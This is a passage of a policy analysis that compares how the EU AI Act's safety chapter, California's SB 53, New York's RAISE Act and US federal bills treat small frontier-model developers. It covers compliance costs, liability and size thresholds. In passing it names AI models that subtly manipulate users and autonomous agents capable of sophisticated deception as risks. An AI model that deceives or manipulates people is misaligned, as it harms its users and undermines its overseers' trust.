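| Checks after the company's own tests | Dangerous models released, per 100 |
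|---|---|
| Outside evaluation, full report | 4 |
| Outside evaluation, thin report | 4.5 |
| No outside evaluation, full report | 8 |
| No outside evaluation, thin report | 9 |

On these numbers, removing the outside evaluation doubles the failures, while a less detailed report increases them by an eighth. Nobody knows the real rates, and the checks would probably miss some of the same dangers. But testing a model again plausibly finds more than reading about the first test. If so, the biggest gap in protection comes from an exception open to companies of every size.

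Merging roles might also raise the initial 10. If the head of research also monitors risk, nobody else on the executive team has the job of objecting when the tests are rushed.

The chapter partly corrects for this through the safety margin every signatory must apply. The margin must allow for how accurate similar assessments have been, and a new lab has no track record. A missing outside evaluation must also count as extra uncertainty. The lab might therefore have to hold back a model that the large company could release, even though the two models are identical.

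### Harm and headcount

In the third draft of the Code of Practice, the chairs wrote that the Code should take the provider's size into account. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson disagreed in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), arguing that "what matters is the scale of the harms, not the provider" and that nobody should take on a project without the resources to handle the liabilities. She also disputed the chairs' assumption that only a few companies would ever have systemic-risk models, because she expects AI development to become decentralised. If she is right, the treatment of small providers will matter more each year.

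Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) reached a similar view on size in a German study, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, although an industry group, the German AI Association, supported their study. In 2025 they interviewed companies and civil society organisations about the whole AI Act. They argue that a hiring tool is no less discriminatory because its provider has fewer than 250 employees. They oppose a general exemption for SMEs and would keep the same standards for everyone, with more help for small firms. Their examples are AI systems rather than general-purpose models, but the argument is at least as strong for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

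Responding to the third draft of the Code, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, likened general-purpose models to engines that power countless applications, and the Code to safety standards for car engines. The comparison also bears on provider size, because a buyer would not expect weaker standards for an engine from a small factory.

In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticized a basic tension in the Act between making requirements proportional to risk and treating small businesses and open source as "basically untouchable". His example was the zero target for exploratory safety research, which applied to SMEs and to providers that released only open-source models. He doubted that anyone could coherently justify an "infinitely lower" burden.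 In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs named "refining our approach to proportionality" as one of their main tasks in the short time since the first draft.

The final chapter largely addresses this criticism. It drops the zero targets and a more serious concession from the third draft. As ACT described it, that concession would have let SMEs without the expertise or money for rigorous evaluations deviate from the standard if they notified the AI Office and agreed an alternative. This would have reduced effort where it protects the public most. The final text requires every signatory's evaluations to be valid and reproducible, with no separate standard for small companies. ACT had complained that the concession was too unpredictable to be useful and wanted clear, tiered requirements instead, but the chairs removed it altogether.

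### Security and monitoring in a small team

Even under identical rules, a small team may protect its model less well. The chapter calls for a security team that watches for alerts and responds promptly. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, so a company needs about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. That is most of the six security staff in the example lab's budget. A start-up of eight people could not do it without hiring an outside monitoring service.

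Signatories also have to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A large company may have staff in most EU countries who would hear about an accident there, while the lab would have to rely on software and user reports.

But small companies have some security advantages. If 15 people can access the weights, there are fewer possible leaks than if 500 can, and signatories to the chapter agree to limit that number. A lab with one model and one computing cluster also has fewer systems to defend. So headcount is a poor guide to how secure a company is, and a regulator would do better to test its defences.

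Under the chapter, poor security calls for more care from any provider. Samwald and colleagues list "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a lab that protects its model weights poorly has more risk to reduce before release.

Brundage suggested deciding which attackers a company should prepare for by comparing the attackers' likely budgets with the cost of what they want to steal. This test does not consider the company's size. The example lab and the large provider have spent about the same on identical weights, so under this test they need the same protection.

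### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

The threat of being sued does less to make companies careful when they have few assets. Shavell (1986) analysed why in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because they lose everything either way. Likewise, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

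In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. If the accident causes a loss *L*, the best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss:

x + p(x) × L

A company with assets *A*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *A*. If it is neutral about risk and has to pay for any accident it causes, it minimises:

x + p(x) × A

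It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are low enough it takes none.

Suppose an AI model could cause an accident costing €10 billion. The probability of the accident is 10% if the provider spends nothing on care, and each €10 million it spends cuts the remaining probability by about 63%. Like Shavell's model, this calculation ignores that spending on care reduces the provider's assets.

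| Assets | Spending on care | Probability of accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion or more | €46 million | 0.1% | €10 million |
| €800 million (example lab) | €21 million | 1.25% | €125 million |
| €100 million or less | Nothing | 10% | €1 billion |

The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less care than it should have. With the numbers above, a company would take full care under a negligence rule once it had about €3.7 billion in assets, compared with €10 billion under strict liability, but the example lab has less than either amount.

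Insurance does not solve this by itself. A person with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear, so they may well not buy the policy. A law could require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements may improve decisions about risk but may also keep out some companies that should be in the market. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't. An insurer would struggle to judge how well a lab had tested a model for dangers nobody has seen before.

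This is a good argument against requiring less effort from poor companies, because the fear of lawsuits deters them less and a duty to test before release has to make up some of the difference. It is a weaker argument against the EU's size classes, because the example lab is legally an SME but has €800 million, more than many companies with thousands of employees. The difference between small and large companies also matters less for the worst harms, since hardly any company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

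### Companies that stay small

A benefit that ends at a certain size gives companies a reason not to grow past that size. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A company of that size must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, and follow stricter rules on collective dismissals, among other duties.

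Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, measured the effect with tax data on French companies from 1995 to 2007. Their main results cover about 200,000 manufacturers. Company sizes normally follow a smooth curve, with steadily fewer companies at each larger size. The researchers found a bulge just below 50 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer companies than the curve predicted above that. From this pattern, they estimated that the rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

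The total loss came to 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Part of this loss came from productive companies that stayed too small. Workers lost the most. Small companies gained because they paid lower wages and didn't have to follow the extra rules.

Rules of this kind can also slow innovation. In the working-paper version of *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) estimated that the French regulation they studied reduced innovation by about 5.4%. Most of the loss came from companies innovating less, and it affected small improvements rather than breakthroughs.

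The AI Act's concessions are probably too small to have much of this effect. SMEs and SMCs get the same relief under the Safety and Security chapter, so the relevant staff limit is 750. Suppose a company just below that limit needs four fewer staff because its Model Report is shorter and its governance structure is simpler. At €200,000 each, it saves €0.8 million a year, or about 0.5% of a €150 million payroll. That is less than a quarter of the French figure, and few companies would give up profitable growth to keep it.

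The 750-employee limit creates a safety problem for companies close to it, though, because every evaluator and security engineer on the payroll counts towards the total. Such a company could stay below the limit by leaving those posts empty or moving the work to contractors. A large investor could also limit its stake to 24%, which would keep its own staff out of the count without changing the model.

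### The same acceptance test

Those who see no conflict can point to Measure 4.2, under which a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The chapter does not adjust this requirement for the provider's size. If the example lab cannot afford enough testing to determine that the risks are acceptable, it is not allowed to release the model.

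However, the chapter leaves the limit to each signatory, which defines its own risk tiers and justifies how they keep the risk acceptable. The large provider might refuse to release a model that gives a trained biologist real help with a pathogen, while the lab might refuse only if the model helps a beginner. Both would then have passed "the same test" with identical models.

This weakens the argument less than it might seem. The lab must explain its tiers in its Framework and give the AI Office unredacted access to it. Small companies may give less detail only in the Model Report, so their Frameworks must describe their criteria as fully as a large company's. The Office can compare the two companies' Frameworks and ask the lab why its limit is looser. Both companies also have the same freedom to choose, so that freedom is a weakness in how the Code treats risk rather than a concession to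 small providers.

### Fixed costs and competition

Small-business groups argue that equal duties weigh more heavily on smaller companies. According to ACT, the third draft's preamble offered flexibility, but the draft "effectively held" smaller companies to the same standards as major developers, which ACT considered an excessive burden. Responding to a consultation on the Commission's guidelines two months later, ACT still welcomed the attempt to adjust expectations to a provider's size. The German appliedAI Institute asked the AI Office to assess the ongoing costs of compliance and simplify the process for SMEs and other providers with few resources.

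The economic argument behind these requests is sound, because compliance costs are mostly fixed and are hardest for companies that only just reach the threshold to absorb. If some of those companies give up, the market will be more concentrated. That could also be a safety issue, since Appendix 1 of the chapter mentions "concentration of power" among the risks that signatories should consider. But fewer developers would also mean fewer opportunities for a dangerous mistake, so it is hard to say whether more competition would make the public safer.

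The best answer to the cost problem is to make the same work cheaper. Hacker and colleagues propose free advice sessions, template documents, standard testing tools and vouchers towards the cost of assessments. Their proposals are mainly meant for AI systems, but most would also suit model providers. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost, which is reasonable if the tests protect them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has already written an example Framework, based on the Code, that anyone may copy. It contains sample wording and blanks for companies to fill in, though METR (2025) warns that it is not necessarily an ideal framework. The template saves a small lab from paying lawyers to work out the structure, but the lab still has to run the tests needed to fill in the blanks.

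Small developers may also benefit from stricter duties on others, because they can learn a lot from what large companies publish about their methods. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the third draft for weakening transparency requirements overall and described this as a concern for smaller actors.

### Users and reach

A small company may have fewer users, and a model that fewer people use can do less of some kinds of harm. For example, a model that subtly manipulates its users is more dangerous with 100 million users than with 10,000. The chapter describes some risks as increasing with a model's reach, and lists the number of business users and end users as a possible source of risk.

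Reach is a good reason to adjust duties, but staff numbers measure it poorly. DeepSeek had at most about 200 employees when its app topped Apple's US download chart in January 2025. The example lab cannot count its users, because anyone can copy the weights and offer the model to their own customers.

How many users a provider has doesn't matter much for the most severe risks. Samwald and colleagues note that for some risks "a small number of actors or events" can cause disproportionate harm. One competent group with a single copy of a model could be enough for a biological attack. A provider with few users could fairly argue for lighter monitoring of manipulation, but not for lighter testing on biological weapons.

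### Reports and safeguards

Writing a long report takes time that staff could spend testing the model, and the length does not make the model safer. Brundage worried that inefficient paperwork would hurt safety's reputation inside companies and distract staff from more pressing problems. Bryson complained that the 61-page safety section of the third draft was too long for its content, and preferred the four pages on copyright.

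The best argument for the shorter Model Report is that a full one would take more time away from testing at a small provider. In the example lab, the few people who understand the biological tests would also have to write about them. If a full report takes four of them three weeks, the lab loses 12 person-weeks of testing. A large company can give most of the writing to other staff.

But writing a detailed justification of why a risk is acceptable helps the company as well as the regulator, because the company has to lay out its reasoning and a colleague who reads it may spot a gap. The company should therefore cut descriptions of method and background before it cuts the justification. The chapter sets the same priority, since it requires even an interim report to contain the reasons for proceeding.

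Brundage's own proposal would replace paperwork with outside assessors, who would work inside a company for a week every few months and then report to the EU on whether it complied. He thought this might particularly suit small businesses that struggle with a long code. It would take up some of the lab's staff time, and the assessors would need very good access. But the AI Office might learn more than it would from a polished report, because assessors on site can ask questions and watch how decisions are made.

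Tiered evaluation would also save effort by concentrating it on the models that need it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recommends reserving the more rigorous and costly tests for certain models, and combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks to identify systemic risks. This would help a small company with a weak model but not the example lab, which is the result a risk-based rule should produce.

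### Whether risk prevails in the Code

Recital (i) of the Safety and Security chapter is the best legal basis for putting risk first, because it ties interpretation to the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The Code as a whole has wider aims, including innovation and a better internal market, but Samwald and colleagues left those out of the rule on interpretation, so a company cannot easily use them to argue for a lenient reading.

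The recital therefore favours the stricter reading where the wording is unclear. For example, it is unclear whether a head of research may monitor their own work, or whether a provider that doesn't appoint an evaluator because the price is high counts as having failed to appoint one. The recital also limits how much a small company may shorten its description of a test, because the AI Office has to be able to tell what the result means.

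Recital (i) cannot override a concession that the chapter expressly grants. Measure 8.1 lets an SME put one board member in charge of oversight, even if a committee would be safer. The presumption of compliance applies only "as appropriate for the systemic risks", but that phrase cannot be read so strictly that the concession has no effect. Article 56(5) of the Act, which ranks above the Code, also requires reporting commitments to reflect the provider's size. Recital (i) can therefore limit how far a small company's reporting is reduced, but it cannot make size irrelevant.

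The AI Office could settle most of these questions either way with a few pages of guidance, as long as the guidance is consistent with the Act.

Under Recital (f), alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety at lower cost count as an advance in the state of the art. This is more useful to small companies than a lenient interpretation. A 120-person lab can save a great deal of effort by automating an evaluation that used to take 30 experts, provided it can demonstrate that the results are at least as good.

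### The sentence missing from Chapter V

The Act contains a clear rule for combining size and risk, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 17(2), in the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lets providers adapt their quality management to their size but requires them to maintain the required rigour and protection "in any event". Under the three-part distinction, this allows effort, but not the required protection, to vary with size.

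The simplified documentation form for high-risk systems is similar in that a small company using it must still cover every required element.

Chapter V has no minimum standard of rigour like the one in Article 17(2), and the better reading is that it did not need one. Article 17(2) has to protect rigour because its first sentence lets a company's size affect how it does the work. Article 55 contains no such permission. Its duties to evaluate models and mitigate risks apply in full to every provider, and Article 56(5) mentions size only for reporting and indicators of progress. One could argue instead that the legislature wrote a minimum standard in Article 17 and deliberately left it out of Chapter V, so size counts for more under Chapter V. But it would be strange if providers of the most powerful models could be less rigorous than the maker of a recruitment tool.

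Other explanations are possible, and the legislature has not published its own. The negotiators added Chapter V late and left most of the detail to a code of practice. They may also have assumed that only large companies would train systemic-risk models, which would have made a rule about small companies seem pointless. That assumption would have been easy to make when the best-known developers all had large budgets and growing workforces. The Omnibus did not revisit it.

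The gap matters most for the Model Report, where the concession depends on what the company can manage rather than on what the AI Office needs to judge the risk. Read literally, the concession could let the company with the fewest staff send the least information about the most dangerous model. An "in any event" sentence would prevent this.

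## Other ways to combine size and risk in one rule

The EU decides whether its stricter duties apply based on the model, then reduces a few of them for small providers. California and New York use the company's size to decide who owes the main duties. The example lab, which has a powerful model and hardly any sales, therefore owes nearly all of the duties in the EU and very few in either state.

### California's two thresholds

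California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out two tests. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

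| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report at release | Publish the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Models used internally | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
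| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or health is in imminent danger | Same |
| Public statements | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework either |
| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against safety staff, and tell them their rights | Also run an anonymous reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

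The example lab used twice the threshold compute, so it is a frontier developer. Its turnover of €10 million is about $11.5 million, which would have to grow more than 43-fold before the lab counted as large. Until then, it can meet its duties at release by publishing a page or two on its website. It must report a critical incident, but the attorney general cannot seek the civil penalty if it doesn't. Its safety staff could still sue it for retaliation.

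California also defines an incident more narrowly than the EU does. If thieves stole the lab's unreleased weights, the EU's Code would require the lab to report it within five days. In California, the theft would count as an incident only if it led to death or injury, or to harm from a catastrophic risk.

The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Avoiding that burden is a fair reason to spare a start-up with an ordinary model, but it does not apply to the example lab, which is small but may well be at the frontier.

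California may correct this. Its Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether to update the definitions so that "large" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A lab with a balance sheet of €800 million is surely well resourced, but a revenue test ignores assets. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance which class it will be in, and whether outsiders can check. A revenue test makes it easy for developers to predict their class, but it is harder for outsiders to check because many AI companies are private.

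### New York's change from spending to revenue

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally measured size by spending. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The example lab spent about five times that on its final run alone, so it would have counted as a large developer.

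On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amended version that closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The lab therefore left the large class, although its model and budget had not changed.

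The original law also covered some distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million. If the lab had made its smaller model by distillation, using 6×10^24 FLOP, the computing would have cost about $16 million at the rent assumed earlier. The final law adopts California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and that definition does not mention distillation. The smaller model is now far below the compute threshold.

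New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Every frontier developer that makes its model available in New York must publish a transparency report by the time of release (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Only large developers must publish a framework, and Davis Polk describes the state's enforcement powers as directed at them. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

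In both states, then, the lab avoids most of its EU obligations. It does not have to write a Framework or a Model Report, run state-of-the-art evaluations, arrange outside testing, protect unreleased weights or name people responsible for systemic risk.

Moving to San Francisco would not free the lab from its EU duties. But if it stayed out of the EU market, it could release its model without a safety test, because neither state would require one. Neither state law covers models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. By the cost estimates above, every small-team model over the EU threshold falls in that range. Illinois has since enacted a third state law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

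### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should target companies instead of models. Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose a different sum or count only spending on computing power.

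Their case against model thresholds rests partly on o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model gave better answers when it had more time to reason, so some of its ability came from computing power used after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly trained with too little computing power to cross the usual American threshold.

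Some dangers come from a company as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might own a strong autonomous agent that lacks secret information about pathogens and a weak model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. Rules for the whole company can cover these cases. They also avoid disputes over when a modified model counts as new, because a company can report at regular intervals on everything it trains and runs.

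Ball and Ramakrishnan add two practical reasons: spending changes more slowly than technology, and legislators without technical training can understand it. A high trigger also spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the five to ten American companies at the frontier.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms.

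Small, capable developers are a harder problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan's regime. If dangerous abilities spread, even models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and a rule for big spenders would miss many of those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that their regime would still be necessary because the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, such as sophisticated deception by autonomous agents. They admit they have no "very good answer" for other developers. They mention a second regime for companies behind the frontier, limits on possessing powerful models (which could threaten personal liberty), and heavy investment in making infrastructure more resilient.

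This reply supports having rules for developers that spend heavily, but it is a poor reason to abolish duties for everyone else. The EU can at least designate a highly capable model that was cheap to train.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger might cover the example lab, depending on when the lab spent its money. If it spent the $2.3 billion estimated earlier for computing within two calendar years, its spending would exceed $1 billion in at least one of them. If it spread the money evenly over three years, it would spend about $770 million a year and would not be covered. Moving part of a training run from December to January could change the result. The spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed is far below the trigger.

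Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed design, in which a developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP would have duties covering all its risky activities. That design would cover the lab regardless of its finances.

### Size tests in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, combines compute, spending and revenue. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. Revenue and spending include those of affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

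| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report at release, report critical incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework, have a yearly independent audit, register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed outside body assess risk management continuously |

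The example lab would meet the large tier's spending test if it had spent the $2.3 billion within the 36 months. The longer period also removes most of the benefit of moving a training run across the new year. But three years of turnover at €10 million a year come to about $35 million, so the lab would stay in the lowest tier. It would enter the large tier at roughly €14.5 million a year, a far smaller increase than California's test requires. A lab that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still avoid the framework and the audit.

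Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model, regardless of the developer's size, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could initially last up to 45 days. This sensibly limits the relief for small companies, but the Secretary would need evidence to act, and companies in the lowest tier would supply less of it.

Representative Scott Franklin defended the spending test in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, saying it would target a handful of companies and spare start-ups. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a small company build a dangerous model with less compute, the regulator could not extend the rules to it.

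By 4 December 2026 there were three major proposals in Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them without mentioning a size threshold in any. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces SAFE AI duties for "frontier labs" and gives no minimum revenue or headcount. It is therefore unclear whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July tiers, or whether the other two proposals treat small developers differently.

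The MONITOR Act would require official approval before the release of an advanced model. If it has no exception for small companies, the lab would face a stricter rule in the United States than in the EU, where providers don't need prior approval.

A compute threshold alone can also include too many companies. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks criticised a draft bill with the same 10^25 FLOP threshold as the EU's, because he expected it to reach much smaller start-ups. He is probably right that it would, since a well-funded start-up can already afford a training run of that size, but whether those start-ups need supervision depends on what their models can do.

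### Equal duties with public help

Governments could also keep the duties the same for all providers and pay for part of the compliance work. A public team could evaluate small providers' models, a shared library could supply the tests, and a secure public computing centre could store weights and run evaluations.

Outside evaluators and chips for testing account for €1.4 million of the lab's €5.4 million compliance budget. If the state provided both, the lab's cost would fall by about a quarter, to €4 million. The saving would matter more to a company that had just reached 10^25 FLOP, whose compliance costs would fall from almost a quarter of its training rent to about 17%. Shared tests could reduce the €1.2 million for internal evaluations, but the lab would still need people to run them. Secure computing could reduce the largest item, the €2.2 million for security, though a centre that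 held several companies' weights would be an attractive target.

Some help already exists, but little of it is for safety work:

- **Computing time.** EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, gives SMEs and start-ups in participating countries free time on its machines through its AI Factories. Under the terms it published in 2025, a company could get up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast procedure and apply for more through a slower one. The lab's evaluation budget assumes 336,000 chip-hours, so the fast procedure would cover about 15%.
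- **Test software.** The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free open-source toolkit for evaluating models. Companies in any country can use it, but they have to supply the expertise and the computing power.
- **Money.** EU state aid rules generally let a member state give a company up to €300,000 over three years without the Commission's approval. A national voucher of that size would pay for most of one outside evaluation in the lab's budget.

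No public body in the EU appears to offer small providers an evaluation on request, and the Code says only that the AI Office "may" help. California has plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but under SB 53 the plans depend on funding, and the cluster is meant for research and wider access to computing power. The group designing it must report by 1 January 2027.

Public help would need its own eligibility test. The SME definition would let the example lab claim a subsidy despite its €800 million, so a limit on assets or past training spending would be fairer. The evaluators should also be separate from the officials who decide on fines. Otherwise, the AI Office might have to punish a company for relying on tests that the office's own staff had run.

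### How the designs compare

| Design | Risk it could miss | Cost to the example lab | Easiest way to avoid it | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules today | Capable models below 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designates them | About €5.4 million in the first year | Distil a stronger model | Difficult, because officials must judge each provider's safety work |
| California and New York | Powerful models from labs with low revenue | Very low | Postpone sales | Easy, with one compute figure and one revenue figure |
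| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Capable models from developers that spend little | Depends on the duties attached, and nothing in years below the trigger | Spread spending over several years | Fairly easy, once the law defines AI research spending |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Unaudited models from labs with low revenue | Low until three-year revenue passes $50 million | Postpone sales | Moderate, with three tiers and 36 months of accounts |
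| EU duties with public help | Same as the EU rules | About €4 million | Same as the EU rules | Hardest, because the state must also run evaluations |

Revenue is the weakest of these measures for deciding who must test a model, because it has little to do with how dangerous the model is or whether the company's investors can pay for safety work. The state laws save the lab about 1% of what it pays to rent computers for its training run, but they leave the public with no assurance that anyone has tested the model.

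Research spending is a better measure of size, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI development can afford to evaluate the result. This measure still misses a team that distils someone else's model for a few million dollars. The EU rules can cover that team through designation, but only if the AI Office notices the model in time.

Applying the same duties to all providers, with public help for small firms, leaves the fewest gaps and removes part of the burden on those firms, but it also requires more public experts than the other options. The experts who could evaluate a small lab's model for free are the same scarce people the AI Office needs for enforcement, so a government that promised this help without hiring more of them would probably provide slower help and weaker supervision.
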